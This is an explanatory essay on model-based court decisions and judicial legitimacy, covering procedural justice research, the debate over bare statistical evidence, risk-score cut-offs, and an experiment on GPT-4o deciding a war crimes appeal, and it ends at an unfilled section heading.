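# Explaining Model-Based Court Decisions to the Public: Probability, Fairness and Judicial Legitimacy

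## What makes people accept a court's decision, and where do models come in?

A court decision is model-based when the judge relies at least partly on the output of a statistical or machine-learning system. That output, called the model-based result, may be a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, a forecast of how a lawsuit will end, or a passage of text. Some American courts have used risk scores for decades. Generative AI, software that produces new text from patterns in its training data, reached the courts much later and spread fast. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) cites a UNESCO survey in which 44 per cent of "judicial operators" (people who work in the justice system) used tools such as ChatGPT for work.

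Most litigants, jurors and citizens who hear of a case have no legal or technical training. A court needs the cooperation of this lay audience more than most public bodies do. Alexander Hamilton wrote in the 1780s that the American federal judiciary had no influence over "either the sword or the purse". Because it commands no soldiers and controls no budget, its orders work largely because people think they ought to follow them. People can accept a model-based decision without having good reason to, so whether they accept it and whether they should are separate questions.

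An invented case helps distinguish the two. A defendant asks a judge for release until trial. A tool compares the defendant's record with old court records and places the defendant in a group in which 30 of every 100 people missed a court date. The judge denies the request.

### Three senses of legitimacy

Lawyers and political scientists use the word "legitimacy" when discussing both questions, often without noticing that they mean different things by it. *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (Fallon, 2005) distinguishes legal, sociological and moral senses of the word, which partly overlap. *Author's Response* (Fallon, 2020), a reply to commentators on a book about the US Supreme Court, defines each sense again.

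A court has sociological legitimacy to the extent that people believe its rulings deserve respect and possibly obedience, whether or not that belief is correct, and a survey can measure it. A morally legitimate judgment does in fact deserve respect, and usually obedience, even from those who think it mistaken. Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria, such as whether the judge had the power to make the order and applied the right test. Moral and legal legitimacy are both forms of normative legitimacy, which concerns whether a court deserves the public's belief in it.

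Fallon uses the Nazi regime to show that one kind of legitimacy can exist without another. The regime may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in 1930s Germany, but it had no moral legitimacy. In a bail hearing, public acceptance and legality can diverge in a similar way. Suppose a judge refuses bail using the tool's score, which a statute forbids. The refusal is unlawful even if the judge listens patiently, the defendant thinks the hearing was fair, the local paper approves and nobody at the hearing notices the error. Conversely, a judge may release a defendant exactly as the law requires, and half the town may decide that the court is a disgrace.

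A decision can also be legitimate without being correct. No court gets every case right, and people disagree about which cases it got wrong, so Fallon treats entitlement to respect as the standard that courts can realistically meet. The defendant may think the refusal was a mistake and still owe it respect. Fallon traces moral legitimacy to several sources, including democratic origin, just results and fair procedure in applying the law. Social psychologists have also put fair procedure at the centre of their account of why people *believe* in courts.

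### Why losers go along

The psychological work began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, who ran laboratory studies of trials in the 1970s. As Peluso Lopes recounts, their participants judged results fairer when the parties controlled the evidence and arguments (an adversarial procedure) than when the judge had more of that control (an inquisitorial one). This was true regardless of who won, so having a say seemed to matter in itself.

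Tom Tyler, a psychologist who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, turned this into a general theory of procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision as distinct from what it decides. In *Procedural Justice and the Courts*, he names four elements. People want *voice*, the chance to tell their side before the judge decides. They want *neutrality*, meaning the judge applies rules consistently and openly and keeps personal opinion out. They want *respect*, both courtesy and regard for their rights. And they want to *trust* the judge's motives, which they infer from whether the judge seems sincere, listens, and tries to do right by everyone involved. In the invented case, voice would include the chance to explain that last year's missed court date fell during a hospital stay.

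Tyler claims that people know they cannot always win, and accept defeat more willingly if the court treated them fairly. The best-known evidence comes from interviews with 1,656 people in Los Angeles and Oakland who had recently dealt with the police or a court, 239 of them with a court. To explain people's willingness to accept a court's decision, Tyler used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a result when the others stay fixed. On a standardised scale, the perceived fairness of the procedure had a weight of .68, the fairness of the outcome .20, and whether the outcome favoured the person −.11. White, Hispanic and African-American respondents reacted in much the same way, as did rich and poor.

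Voice contributed most to the sense of a fair procedure (.55), followed by neutrality (.49), trust (.30) and respect (.28). Voice worked indirectly, in that people who had had their say came to see the judge as more neutral, respectful and trustworthy. This ranking may not be stable, though. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* reports that fairness is linked to the legitimacy of courts mostly through judgments that judges are trustworthy and care about the public, and less through voice and neutrality.

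According to Tyler, treatment matters so much because people take it as a sign of their standing. A judge who listens treats the defendant as a full member of the community, and someone who belongs feels bound by the community's rules. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, accordingly describe legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey together with trust and confidence in legal authorities. The effects may last. Tyler cites an Australian study of drivers arrested while drunk. Finding their hearing fairer led drivers to see the law as more legitimate two years later, and those who did reoffended over the next two years at about a quarter of the rate of those who saw it as less legitimate.

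### The dispute over the evidence

Nearly all of these figures are correlations, so they don't establish that fair treatment leads people to accept a result. It may, but people who have accepted a result may also remember the hearing as fairer, and people who grew up trusting judges may report both fairness and acceptance however the judge behaved.

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this point in an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (Volume 13, 2017). They accepted that studies repeatedly link perceived fairness to perceived legitimacy, and legitimacy to obeying the law. But they argued that nobody had established that changing how officials actually treat people changes either belief or behaviour. Tyler agreed that research on policing itself was thin, but replied that large literatures in social psychology and management, including experiments,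 make the causal story plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep answered that the two sides now agreed about the state of the evidence but differed over how frankly to tell policymakers about its weaknesses.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, raise a more basic objection than the shortage of randomised trials. They argue that people form their views of the law over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, so we should not expect one encounter to change those views much. They still favour fair treatment, because they think it is valuable whatever its effect on crime rates.

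Trials have since filled some of the gap, at least for the police. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomised 120 high-crime streets in three American cities and gave the officers on half of them 40 hours of training in the four elements. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained saw fairer behaviour from the trained ones. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the other streets, and residents reported less harassment. But residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police did not change, and the link from fair treatment to legitimacy is the one Tyler's theory most needs. Untrained officers still did roughly half the policing on the streets assigned to trained officers, so the trial may have understated the effect.

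Survey evidence is mixed. *The process based model of policing revisited* (2025) followed 617 people in Baltimore over three survey rounds and found little sign that feeling fairly treated increased their later sense of obligation to obey, but some sign of the reverse. *A test of procedural justice theory in 30 countries* (2026) found that, in most of the countries, fairness and legitimacy account for cooperation with the police better than effectiveness and fear of crime do. The association therefore holds in many countries, but its cause remains unsettled.

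Evidence from courtrooms is scarcer. Hulst, van den Bos and colleagues (2017), in *On Why Procedural Justice Matters in Court Hearings*, ran two field experiments with litigants in Dutch bankruptcy and criminal hearings. Before the hearing, they asked a random selection to recall times when they had acted without caring what others thought. Among these litigants, perceived fairness was less strongly linked to trust in judges and to the legitimate power they granted them than it was among the others. The researchers suggest that people rely on fairness when they are cautiously trying to make sense of an unfamiliar and worrying situation. But the experiments randomised the litigants' state of mind and did not vary the judges' conduct. *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges* (2024) adds that the strength of the link depends on context, including what litigants have at stake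 in the outcome. The association between fair treatment and acceptance therefore seems solid, in courts as elsewhere, but it is much less certain that a court can increase acceptance by treating people more fairly.

### Why courts give reasons

In most legal systems, a judge must give reasons for a decision such as refusing release. Peluso Lopes derives a right to a reasoned judgment from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial but does not explicitly mention reasons.

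The losing party needs reasons most. They show the defendant that the judge heard the point about the hospital and explain why it was not enough, which is how Tyler thinks judges should treat arguments they reject. They also let the defendant decide whether to appeal. An appeal court does not usually rehear the whole case. It reads what the judge wrote and checks whether the judge applied the right rule, overlooked something important or relied on something improper. If the judge wrote only "Refused: high risk", the appeal court would have almost nothing to check.

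Judges disagree about how far to write with the public in mind. When the US Supreme Court declined to overrule the constitutional right to abortion in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the plurality opinion urged the Court to act so that people could accept its decisions as "grounded truly in principle". When the Court did overrule that right in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health* (2022), Justice Alito wrote that concern about the public's reaction must not affect its decisions. Courts can give reasons for their rulings under either view. Robinson and Evans (2025) write in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?* that without reasons, rulings become little more than arbitrary exercises of power.

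Robinson and Evans also tested whether the public notices good reasoning. Participants watched a video of a police car chase (861 people) or of an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic (1,785 people), then read a news story with an excerpt from a simulated judgment. The researchers varied at random who won and how the judge wrote. The even-handed version called the case difficult and credited the loser with a good point, while the one-sided version called the answer obvious. Even-handed reasoning raised ratings of the judge's fairness by about 5 per cent in the chase study and 3 per cent in the protest study, while agreeing with the result raised them by 20 and 33 per cent. The judge's style made no difference to belief in the legitimacy of courts.

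These results seem to conflict with Tyler's, but the studies may have looked at different kinds of people. Robinson and Evans chose topics that divide Americans by political identity, and their readers had no case of their own. About a third also failed to recall which style of reasoning they had read. A defendant in an ordinary bail hearing may respond more like Tyler's interviewees. Careful wording seems to do little to increase acceptance among the wider public, who learn of a judgment only from the news.

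### What the models compute, and who sees it

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on such tools. The best known in the United States are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and the commercial product COMPAS. Most of these tools use fairly old-fashioned statistics, despite the talk of AI. The PSA uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated from past cases how much each factor shifts the odds, then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easy. In the invented case, the tool might give two points for an earlier missed date and one for a pending charge, for a total of three. Of past defendants who also scored three, 30 in 100 missed a date.

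Someone must then decide whether 30 in 100 counts as "high risk". A low cut-off wrongly labels more people who would have turned up, while a high one misses more people who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing between these errors is a question of values, which cannot be answered with data. The scores are only moderately good at ranking people by risk. One review of six pretrial tools found that they scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The judge sees the score and the lawyers on both sides usually do too, but the defendant may learn of it only if someone mentions it aloud. The judge still decides, and often departs from the recommendation. So far the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

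A predicted case outcome is a forecast of what a court will do. A system looks for patterns in past judgments and uses them to estimate the chance of each result in a new case. For example, if tenants suing for the return of a deposit won 70 of 100 past cases with similar features, the forecast for a new tenant is a 70 per cent chance of winning. The obvious users are lawyers and their clients deciding whether to sue or settle. Judges may also see a version of the forecast. Peluso Lopes describes proposals in which a system selects similar earlier cases and suggests a decision, leaving the judge to supply the legal reasoning. Accuracy here means matching what earlier judges decided, so if they were wrong about deposits, an accurate forecast will repeat their mistake.

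A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, computes something less directly related to the case. Given some text, it estimates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until it has a full answer. The same request can produce different wording each time. Some judges have used such models to summarise case law, do legal research and draft judgments. In the bail case, a judge might type in a few notes and ask for a paragraph explaining the refusal. Often only the judge or a clerk sees the raw output. The defendant, the appeal court and the public see the finished judgment, and they may never learn that a model wrote part of it unless a court rule requires disclosure.

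Peluso Lopes lists faster handling of backlogs, more consistent decisions and relief from the well-documented biases of human judges as reasons for courts to use AI, but argues that it can damage perceptions of fairness in ways that human judging does not. Tyler's elements suggest how this might happen. A risk tool applies the same weights to everyone, which ought to help with neutrality. But it uses only recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history, so it leaves out the hospital stay, and defendants have a voice only if the judge is willing to look past the score. Some of the resistance may come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. In research on courts it appears as a human–AI fairness gap, the difference in how fair people rate the same decision when they think a human made it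 and when they think an algorithm did.

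## Why does a probability fit badly in a court's judgment?

People disliked deciding cases by numbers long before any court used an algorithm. Lawyers and philosophers usually discuss this dislike using a hypothetical accident. Late at night, a bus forces a woman's car off the road, and she cannot see which company runs it. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the buses in town and a rival runs the rest. Nobody has any other evidence. She sues the Blue Bus Company.

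In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, which sounds like a probability above 50 per cent. Suppose a bus injures a woman who knows it was blue, and her only evidence against the defendant company is that it operates 80 per cent of the blue buses on the route. If a probability above 50 per cent is enough, she wins easily. Yet most people will not hold the company liable on that figure alone, and American courts have tended to agree, as in the Massachusetts case of *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe made the puzzle famous in his 1971 article *Trial by Mathematics*, and Harvard Wiki's *Blue Bus* reproduces his version. The woman has only bare statistical evidence, which gives the frequency of something in a group and nothing specific to the event in question.

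In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested people's reluctance to base a verdict on statistics alone. His participants judged a claim by a woman who had watched a bus kill her dog but could not identify the bus. Some learned only that the Blue Bus Company ran 80 per cent of the buses on that road. Others learned that an attendant had logged a blue bus at the time, and that his log was right 80 per cent of the time. Both groups put the chance that a blue bus had killed the dog at about 80 per cent, but far more people in the second group held the company liable. People can therefore believe that a claim is 80 per cent likely and still decline to act on it, so their reluctance does not come from misreading the number.

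Wells thought that people want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If a blue bus did not kill the dog, the attendant's log was wrong, but the company's share of the traffic is 80 per cent either way. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, explored a rival explanation, that a bare statistic makes it easy to imagine the other company's bus killing the dog. Later researchers have replicated the effect without settling its cause. The experiments cannot show whether participants were right to be reluctant to find the company liable.

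### The bail case is not quite the blue bus

In the bail case, 70 of every 100 people in the defendant's group returned for court, but that figure does not show whether this defendant would. If the judge refused to release anyone in the group, 70 of every 100 people jailed would be people who would have returned.

The judge in the blue bus case must decide whether something happened, and the judge in a bail case must decide how risky release would be. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Susan Haack between "probably, S did X" and "S will probably do X". The probability in the first measures our uncertainty about a fact, while in the second it is part of the claim itself. A bail judge has to find an elevated risk that the defendant will flee or offend, but need not find that the defendant *will*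 do so. A statistic about risk is therefore at least the right kind of answer to the judge's question.

That reply is partly right, but the risk still belongs to a group, and somebody chose the group. This defendant missed an earlier court date while in hospital. If the tool recorded medical excuses, it would compare the defendant with a different, smaller group, of whom perhaps 15 in 100 missed a date, or perhaps 40, even though the defendant would be the same person with the same intentions. "A 30 per cent risk" therefore describes the defendant using only the facts that the tool happens to record, while the judge's question is not limited to those facts.

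### What a trial expresses

Tribe was arguing against people who wanted more mathematics in trials. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain how to multiply probabilities, then invited the jury to estimate how unlikely it was that anyone but the accused matched the witnesses' descriptions. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Two other writers then proposed a more careful method, in which jurors would use a formula to update their belief in guilt as evidence came in. Tribe concluded that lawyers had greatly exaggerated how useful such methods were. He added that even if they made trials significantly more accurate, they would conflict too deeply with other values for courts to use them generally.

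One of his worries was that numbers would crowd out what could not be measured. Jurors given a precise figure would come to see their task as mechanical, and would forget to bring their intuition and their sense of the community's values to the verdict. The modest effect of risk tools on bail decisions so far gives this prediction little support, though judges who see scores every day may be less impressed by them than a juror who sees one in a lifetime.

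Tribe also worried about what a conviction expresses. If a court tells jurors to convict when they are 95 per cent sure, the community announces that it will knowingly punish some people despite a numerical doubt about the guilt of each. Requiring jurors to be sure, he thought, shows respect for the accused, even though everyone knows that jurors make mistakes.

Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, regards this kind of aversion as squeamishness. Courts convict some innocent people whether or not anyone writes down the rate, and leaving it unwritten spares none of them. That seems right about the consequences, but it doesn't fully answer Tribe, whose point was about what officials do to a person in public. Tribe's argument has less force at a bail hearing, where judges already openly detain people because of a risk, without claiming to be certain.

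In *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus*, Charles Nesson (1986) restates his 1985 argument that a court applies rules of the form "given that such and such happened, these results follow", so it needs a conclusion about what happened that people can accept as history. From the traffic figures we can conclude that a blue bus *probably* hit the plaintiff, but not that one did, because the evidence concerns a class of accidents and offers no way to get from the class to this one. The same finding would extend to every other plaintiff hit by an unidentified bus, so a company with 80 per cent of the buses would pay for all of those accidents.

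Nesson did not want courts to demand more or better statistics. The article's main case concerns John Lilley, a soldier who had handled the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam and died of leukaemia. The judge dismissed the claim because no study of veterans had established that the chemical caused such illnesses. Nesson thought a jury should have heard the doctor who reviewed Lilley's exposure, his symptoms and the scientific literature and concluded that the chemical had caused his illness. For Nesson, an outcome is "probable" in the legal sense if it best achieves a just and acceptable resolution. A doctor's judgment about one patient may therefore be enough even when a large study is inconclusive, while an 80 per cent share of the traffic may not be.

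That definition depends on the word "acceptable". Whether the public will accept a verdict is a question of sociological legitimacy, and a verdict can be accepted without deserving to be. Shaviro applies this point to the blue bus case. If 80 per cent is the only reasonable estimate, and we regret errors against either side equally, then ruling for the company means choosing the less likely story because it looks better. Concern about injustice would favour the plaintiff so strongly that the judge should direct the jury to find for her.

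Nesson's argument partly applies to the bail order, even though a refusal of release is not a statement about the past. The score supports only the statement that "people with this record miss court 30 times in 100", but the order keeps one particular person in jail. The defendant can accept the statement and still ask what it has to do with the order.

### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

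Philosophers have tried to say what that missing connection is. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) reviews the main attempts and applies one to software in courts. The paper begins with a starker case than the bus, in which a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard and 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one prisoner refusing to join in, but nobody can tell who it was. Prosecutors charge one of the hundred. The probability of guilt is 99 per cent, above the 90 to 95 per cent that commentators attach to "beyond reasonable doubt", yet a conviction would plainly be unjust.

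Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that good evidence has an appropriate causal link with the fact it supports. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, whereas the accident did not cause the company's market share. David Enoch and his colleagues proposed a test they call sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if we would most probably not have had it if the claim had been false. The figure of 99 in 100 fails this test because it would also have been available against an innocent prisoner.

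Schmidt and colleagues reject both accounts because of what they imply about honest mistakes. If a reliable witness reports a blue bus and happens to be wrong, then no blue bus caused the report, and the report exists although the claim is false. The testimony would fail both tests. But jurors hear testimony precisely because they do not yet know whether it is true, so a test they can apply only when they know the answer is no use to them. (Enoch and his colleagues have a reply, which is to ask how the evidence would behave if the claim were true.)

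Schmidt and colleagues prefer an account by the philosopher Martin Smith, who calls it normic support. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if it would take more explaining for the evidence to exist and the claim to be false than for the evidence to exist and the claim to be true. Suppose a video shows a prisoner striking the guard, and the prisoner turns out to be innocent. We would look for an explanation, such as someone having tampered with the tape. But if a prisoner convicted on the 99-in-100 figure turns out to be innocent, nothing needs explaining, since one of the hundred had to be innocent. In the plain version on Oxford University Press's blog, anyone who relied on the companies' shares of the buses and was wrong simply "took a gamble".

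Schmidt and colleagues apply this to *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case from Wisconsin. The judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, gave him a high probability of reoffending. Loomis objected that the score described people like him rather than Loomis himself. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley conceded the point but upheld the sentence because the judge had also relied on information specific to Loomis. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter. COMPAS is a trade secret, so a judge cannot tell how well its calculation fits the individual, and may give the other information too little weight beside a number that seems objective.

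Schmidt and colleagues contrast a COMPAS score with a mother's testimony that her son has been on a downward spiral for years, taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the law. If he then stopped offending, people would ask what had changed, and perhaps learn that he had found religion or a steady partner. If a man with a high COMPAS score stops offending, nobody needs to ask, because many people with high scores stop. Schmidt and colleagues leave pretrial decisions aside, but the same test applies there. Nobody needs to explain why the defendant with the 30-in-100 score turned up for trial, but people would want an explanation if the defendant had bought a one-way ticket abroad and still turned up.

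This account of the difference is persuasive, but it does not show that the mother is right more often than the score. Schmidt and colleagues admit that evidence about the individual may be unreliable too. Chiao uses the same point to object to the sensitivity test, in which a court considers what the evidence in a single case would have been had the facts been different. Over many cases, evidence that fails the test may produce fewer wrong verdicts than evidence that passes. If eyewitnesses are right 70 times in 100 and the traffic figures are right 80 times in 100, a court that insists on eyewitnesses makes ten extra mistakes in every hundred cases.

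The case for refusing bare statistics probably has to be partly moral. Schmidt and colleagues draw on the philosopher Renée Jorgensen, who argues that each of us has a claim to an equal share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. A person who serves a longer sentence because others of the same age and background reoffend bears an extra burden for everyone else's safety, without having done anything to incur it. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* places the wrong in the state's attitude. On its account, trials risk harming innocent people, so the state must guard against that harm, and it may not ignore the possibility of innocence that bare statistics leave open.

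Enoch and his colleagues also argue that if a company's liability depends on its share of the traffic, its drivers gain nothing in court by driving carefully. Chiao answers that people also obey the law because they think it legitimate or share its morals, so the loss of deterrence may be small, and nobody has measured it. In the bail case, the incentive that matters is to return to court. Before the hearing, a defendant can do nothing to improve a score based on age and past charges.

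### "All evidence is probabilistic"

The usual reply to these objections is that courts already rely on probabilities. An eyewitness is worth hearing only because people generally identify faces fairly well, which is a statistical generalisation even if nobody says so in court. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further, arguing that statistical evidence alone should be enough for a verdict.

Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, a judge defers to a tool that weighs the arrestee's age, sex and alleged crime. In the other, a judge weighs those factors but also considers the arrestee's demeanour, criminal record, unemployment and drug use, and orders detention. The second judge generalises just as much as the tool, from beliefs about what unemployed people or drug users tend to do. The main difference is that somebody has checked the tool's generalisations against data, while the judge's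 come from one person's experience.

Courts also accept explicit statistics more often than the bus puzzle suggests. They use consumer surveys to decide whether a trademark confuses people, and they have used statistics in mass injury claims where the harm is clear but the responsible manufacturer is not. DNA evidence is the hardest example for sceptics. In a "cold hit" case, the police find a suspect by searching a database for the DNA profile from the scene, and the evidence may consist of little more than a match and an estimate of how rare the profile is. Martell Chubbs faced a murder charge in California on the strength of such a calculation by a program called TrueAllele. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a match of this kind can, in some cases, give normic support and so count as evidence about the individual.

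DNA evidence exists because a particular person came into contact with the scene and left a trace, which is not true of the Blue Bus Company's market share or a risk score. If that is the relevant difference, a court can convict on DNA without being committed to jailing people on a risk score.

Requiring evidence about the individual can work against the weaker party. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia produced statistics showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to receive the death penalty than killers of black victims. The US Supreme Court assumed that the figures were sound but ruled against him by five votes to four, because he had not shown that any official had discriminated against him personally. Chiao takes this and similar cases as a warning against drawing firm rules from the bus and prison-yard examples. The argument that all evidence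 is probabilistic refutes the idea that numbers are foreign to law, but it gives much less support to the claim that any sufficiently high probability is enough for a judgment.

### Someone has to choose the cut-off

However the judge arrives at a probability, the ruling must be yes or no, as when deciding whether to release a defendant. Like the label "high risk", the ruling needs a cut-off, and simple arithmetic shows that choosing the cut-off involves a value judgment.

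Shaviro gives the criminal version. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as regrettable as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 95 per cent. At exactly 95 per cent, convicting 100 people would produce five wrongful convictions, for a total harm of 95 (5 × 19). Acquitting all 100 would free 95 guilty people, which is also a total harm of 95. Convicting does less harm than acquitting only above that probability.

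The same calculation works for bail. Of 100 defendants like ours, detaining everyone needlessly jails 70 people, and releasing everyone leads to 30 missed court dates. Detention is therefore the lesser harm only if a missed date is more than about 2.3 times as bad as jailing someone who would have come. A judge who thinks the two errors equally bad should detain only when the risk is above 50 per cent, and so should release this defendant. A judge who thinks a missed date is four times as bad has a cut-off of 20 per cent, and so should refuse bail. These judges can reach different decisions even if they both accept the tool's figure and agree on every fact about the defendant. If the tool prints "high risk" beside the number, its designers, or the officials who adopted it, have already chosen a cut-off for the judge, and the defendant may never learn this.

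Civil cases look simpler, because the cut-off of 50 per cent treats both sides' errors alike. Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, show that this cut-off works for one kind of prediction and distorts another. Suppose a cyclist sues a delivery company after a speeding car injures her. Image software finds it 80 per cent likely that the number plate in a blurry photograph belongs to the company's driver. The car either was his or was not, and treating 80 per cent as proof keeps errors low. Casey and Niblett compare this to guessing the colour of balls drawn from an urn that holds 80 black and 20 white. Someone who always guesses black is right 80 times in 100, while someone who guesses black 80 times and white 20 times can expect to be right only 68 times (64 times on the black guesses and four on the white; their article mistakenly gives 72).

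Now suppose everyone agrees that he was driving, and the dispute is whether the law counts him as the company's employee. Software that compares the case with past judgments puts the chance of that ruling at 80 per cent. Here the figure means that courts would find for the cyclist in about 80 of 100 such cases, not that a fact is uncertain. If a court treats everything above 50 per cent as a win, all 100 will win, and the software will have changed the law it was supposed to predict. Claims with a 49 per cent chance, which now tend to settle for about half their value, would become worthless, and claims at 51 per cent would be worth the full amount. The parties would then fight over which software the court should use.

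Casey and Niblett consider three ways to handle a plaintiff with an 80 per cent chance of winning. The court could award 80 per cent of the damages, but then defendants with a 2 per cent chance of losing would always pay something. It could find for 80 of every 100 such plaintiffs, chosen by lot, which openly treats identical people differently. Or it could let the software decide only the near-certain cases, below 5 per cent or above 95, and send the rest to a judge, which saves time only to the extent that the court widens those bands. None of these is obviously correct, and Casey and Niblett do not claim otherwise. Judges in bail cases have even fewer options, because they can impose conditions on release but cannot jail someone in proportion to a risk.

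### The probabilities behind fluent prose

A risk tool displays its number, but a large language model normally doesn't display the probabilities it uses to choose each word of a draft judgment. The draft therefore reads as if its author had made up their mind.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) offers a rare view of what lies behind such prose. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, an appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. A military commander appeals against a conviction for aiding war crimes, and the court must decide whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The case had four versions. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant had either shown remorse and worked for reconciliation after the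 war or shown no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with identical materials. They set the model's temperature, which controls how often it departs from the most likely words, to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was unrepentant, the model upheld the conviction 24 times and reversed it once. When the precedent pointed towards reversal, the model's decisions varied much more. The paper's regression results imply that it upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of those runs. Every run produced a paragraph of legal reasons, and in the paper's example the reasons begin with the claim that it is "clear" that the conviction was well-founded.

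A judge who asks a language model about a case once receives one answer, with no sign that another run might have gone the other way. Setting the temperature to zero would make the answers more repeatable, but the model would still assign probabilities to possible words and choose the likeliest. The judge could not tell from the answer whether the model was nearly evenly balanced on the case or strongly favored one outcome.

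The model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. When Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it forecast 18 votes for upholding the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. One of the versions with 18 votes had a remorseful defendant and a precedent supporting conviction. Acting as the judge in that version, the model had upheld the conviction every time, yet it expected seven of the 25 judges to dissent. A defendant who reads the finished judgment sees neither figure, and so has no number to challenge.

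### Judges are uncertain too

Human judges do not state how uncertain they are either, and they are not very consistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, a magistrate heard from the prosecution and the public defender, then decided whether to release the person on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front, or to set a sum to pay. The study matched similar cases and found that a magistrate treated them alike 76 per cent of the time. Two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or under.

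The researchers also tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about things such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of decisions, after the researchers set aside the cases that no good tree could explain. But the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, so always refusing would already match most of their decisions. Still, the magistrates seem to follow fairly simple patterns, which differ from one magistrate to the next.

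If the defendant in the bail case would be free under one magistrate and in jail under another, it is hard to say that a human hearing judges the individual while the tool merely sorts people into groups. The tool would at least give the same figure in every courtroom. However, the cases that no tree could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's decisions, are evidence that hearings do respond to the individual. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of a sample of these cases and traced every one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or some detail that the magistrate had mentioned and the database lacked. The hospital stay would be a detail of this last kind. A hearing may change the result for only a few defendants, but the tool cannot identify them.

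### Is legal accuracy what legitimacy requires?

In *Judge AI*, the language model followed the law more closely than the judges did. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it only about 40 per cent of the time. Remorse after the war had no legal bearing on the question they had to decide. Across the whole experiment, the model responded to the precedent and not to the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the reverse. They even upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it supported the conviction.

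The 31 judges were spread over four versions of the experiment, so a few votes could change the results, and each judge had only an hour. The precedent was also persuasive, not binding, so judges could depart from it without breaking a rule. Posner and Saran note that a judge might have taken remorse as a sign that the defendant never intended to help the crimes, which *would* be relevant. The model did not follow precedent perfectly either, since it usually upheld the conviction even when the precedent favoured reversal. Law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment behaved much as the model did.

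Posner and Saran hesitate over that last result because nobody thinks students are qualified to be judges. Legal formalists think a judge should apply the legal materials and ignore everything else, and by that standard the model did better. Legal realists observe that judges also respond to morality, policy and their sense of the person in front of them, and some people think experienced judges are right to do so. Posner and Saran do not choose between these views.

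In Fallon's terms, the model does better on one part of legal legitimacy, because it applied the relevant test and ignored a factor that should not have counted. It is less clear whether its rulings would be more legitimate *morally*. A judge who goes easier on a remorseful defendant may be showing mercy, or may be favouring people who come across well. Nobody outside can tell which, because none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If they were being merciful, no appeal court could review that mercy and no other defendant could ask for it. This counts seriously against the human judges, even if everybody watching approved of the result.

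When Posner and Saran told the model that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's good works, dismissed them, and upheld the conviction more often than before. It also stopped responding to the precedent. Newer models might well follow the instruction better, but someone would then have to decide how much sympathy they should show.

The war crimes appeal also makes the idea of legal accuracy look stronger than it is, because the experiment supplied a standard for measuring it. The bail case has such a standard only in part. Bail law commonly requires a judge to consider the defendant's own circumstances, so a ruling that ignores the hospital stay is a legal error, and following the law more accurately would mean paying closer attention to the person. But once the judge has considered everything, the legal materials don't settle whether a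 missed court date is 2.3 times as bad as a needless stay in jail. That answer can't be tested for accuracy, and the defendant can reasonably ask who gave it and by what right.

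## Do people accept decisions made by an algorithm?

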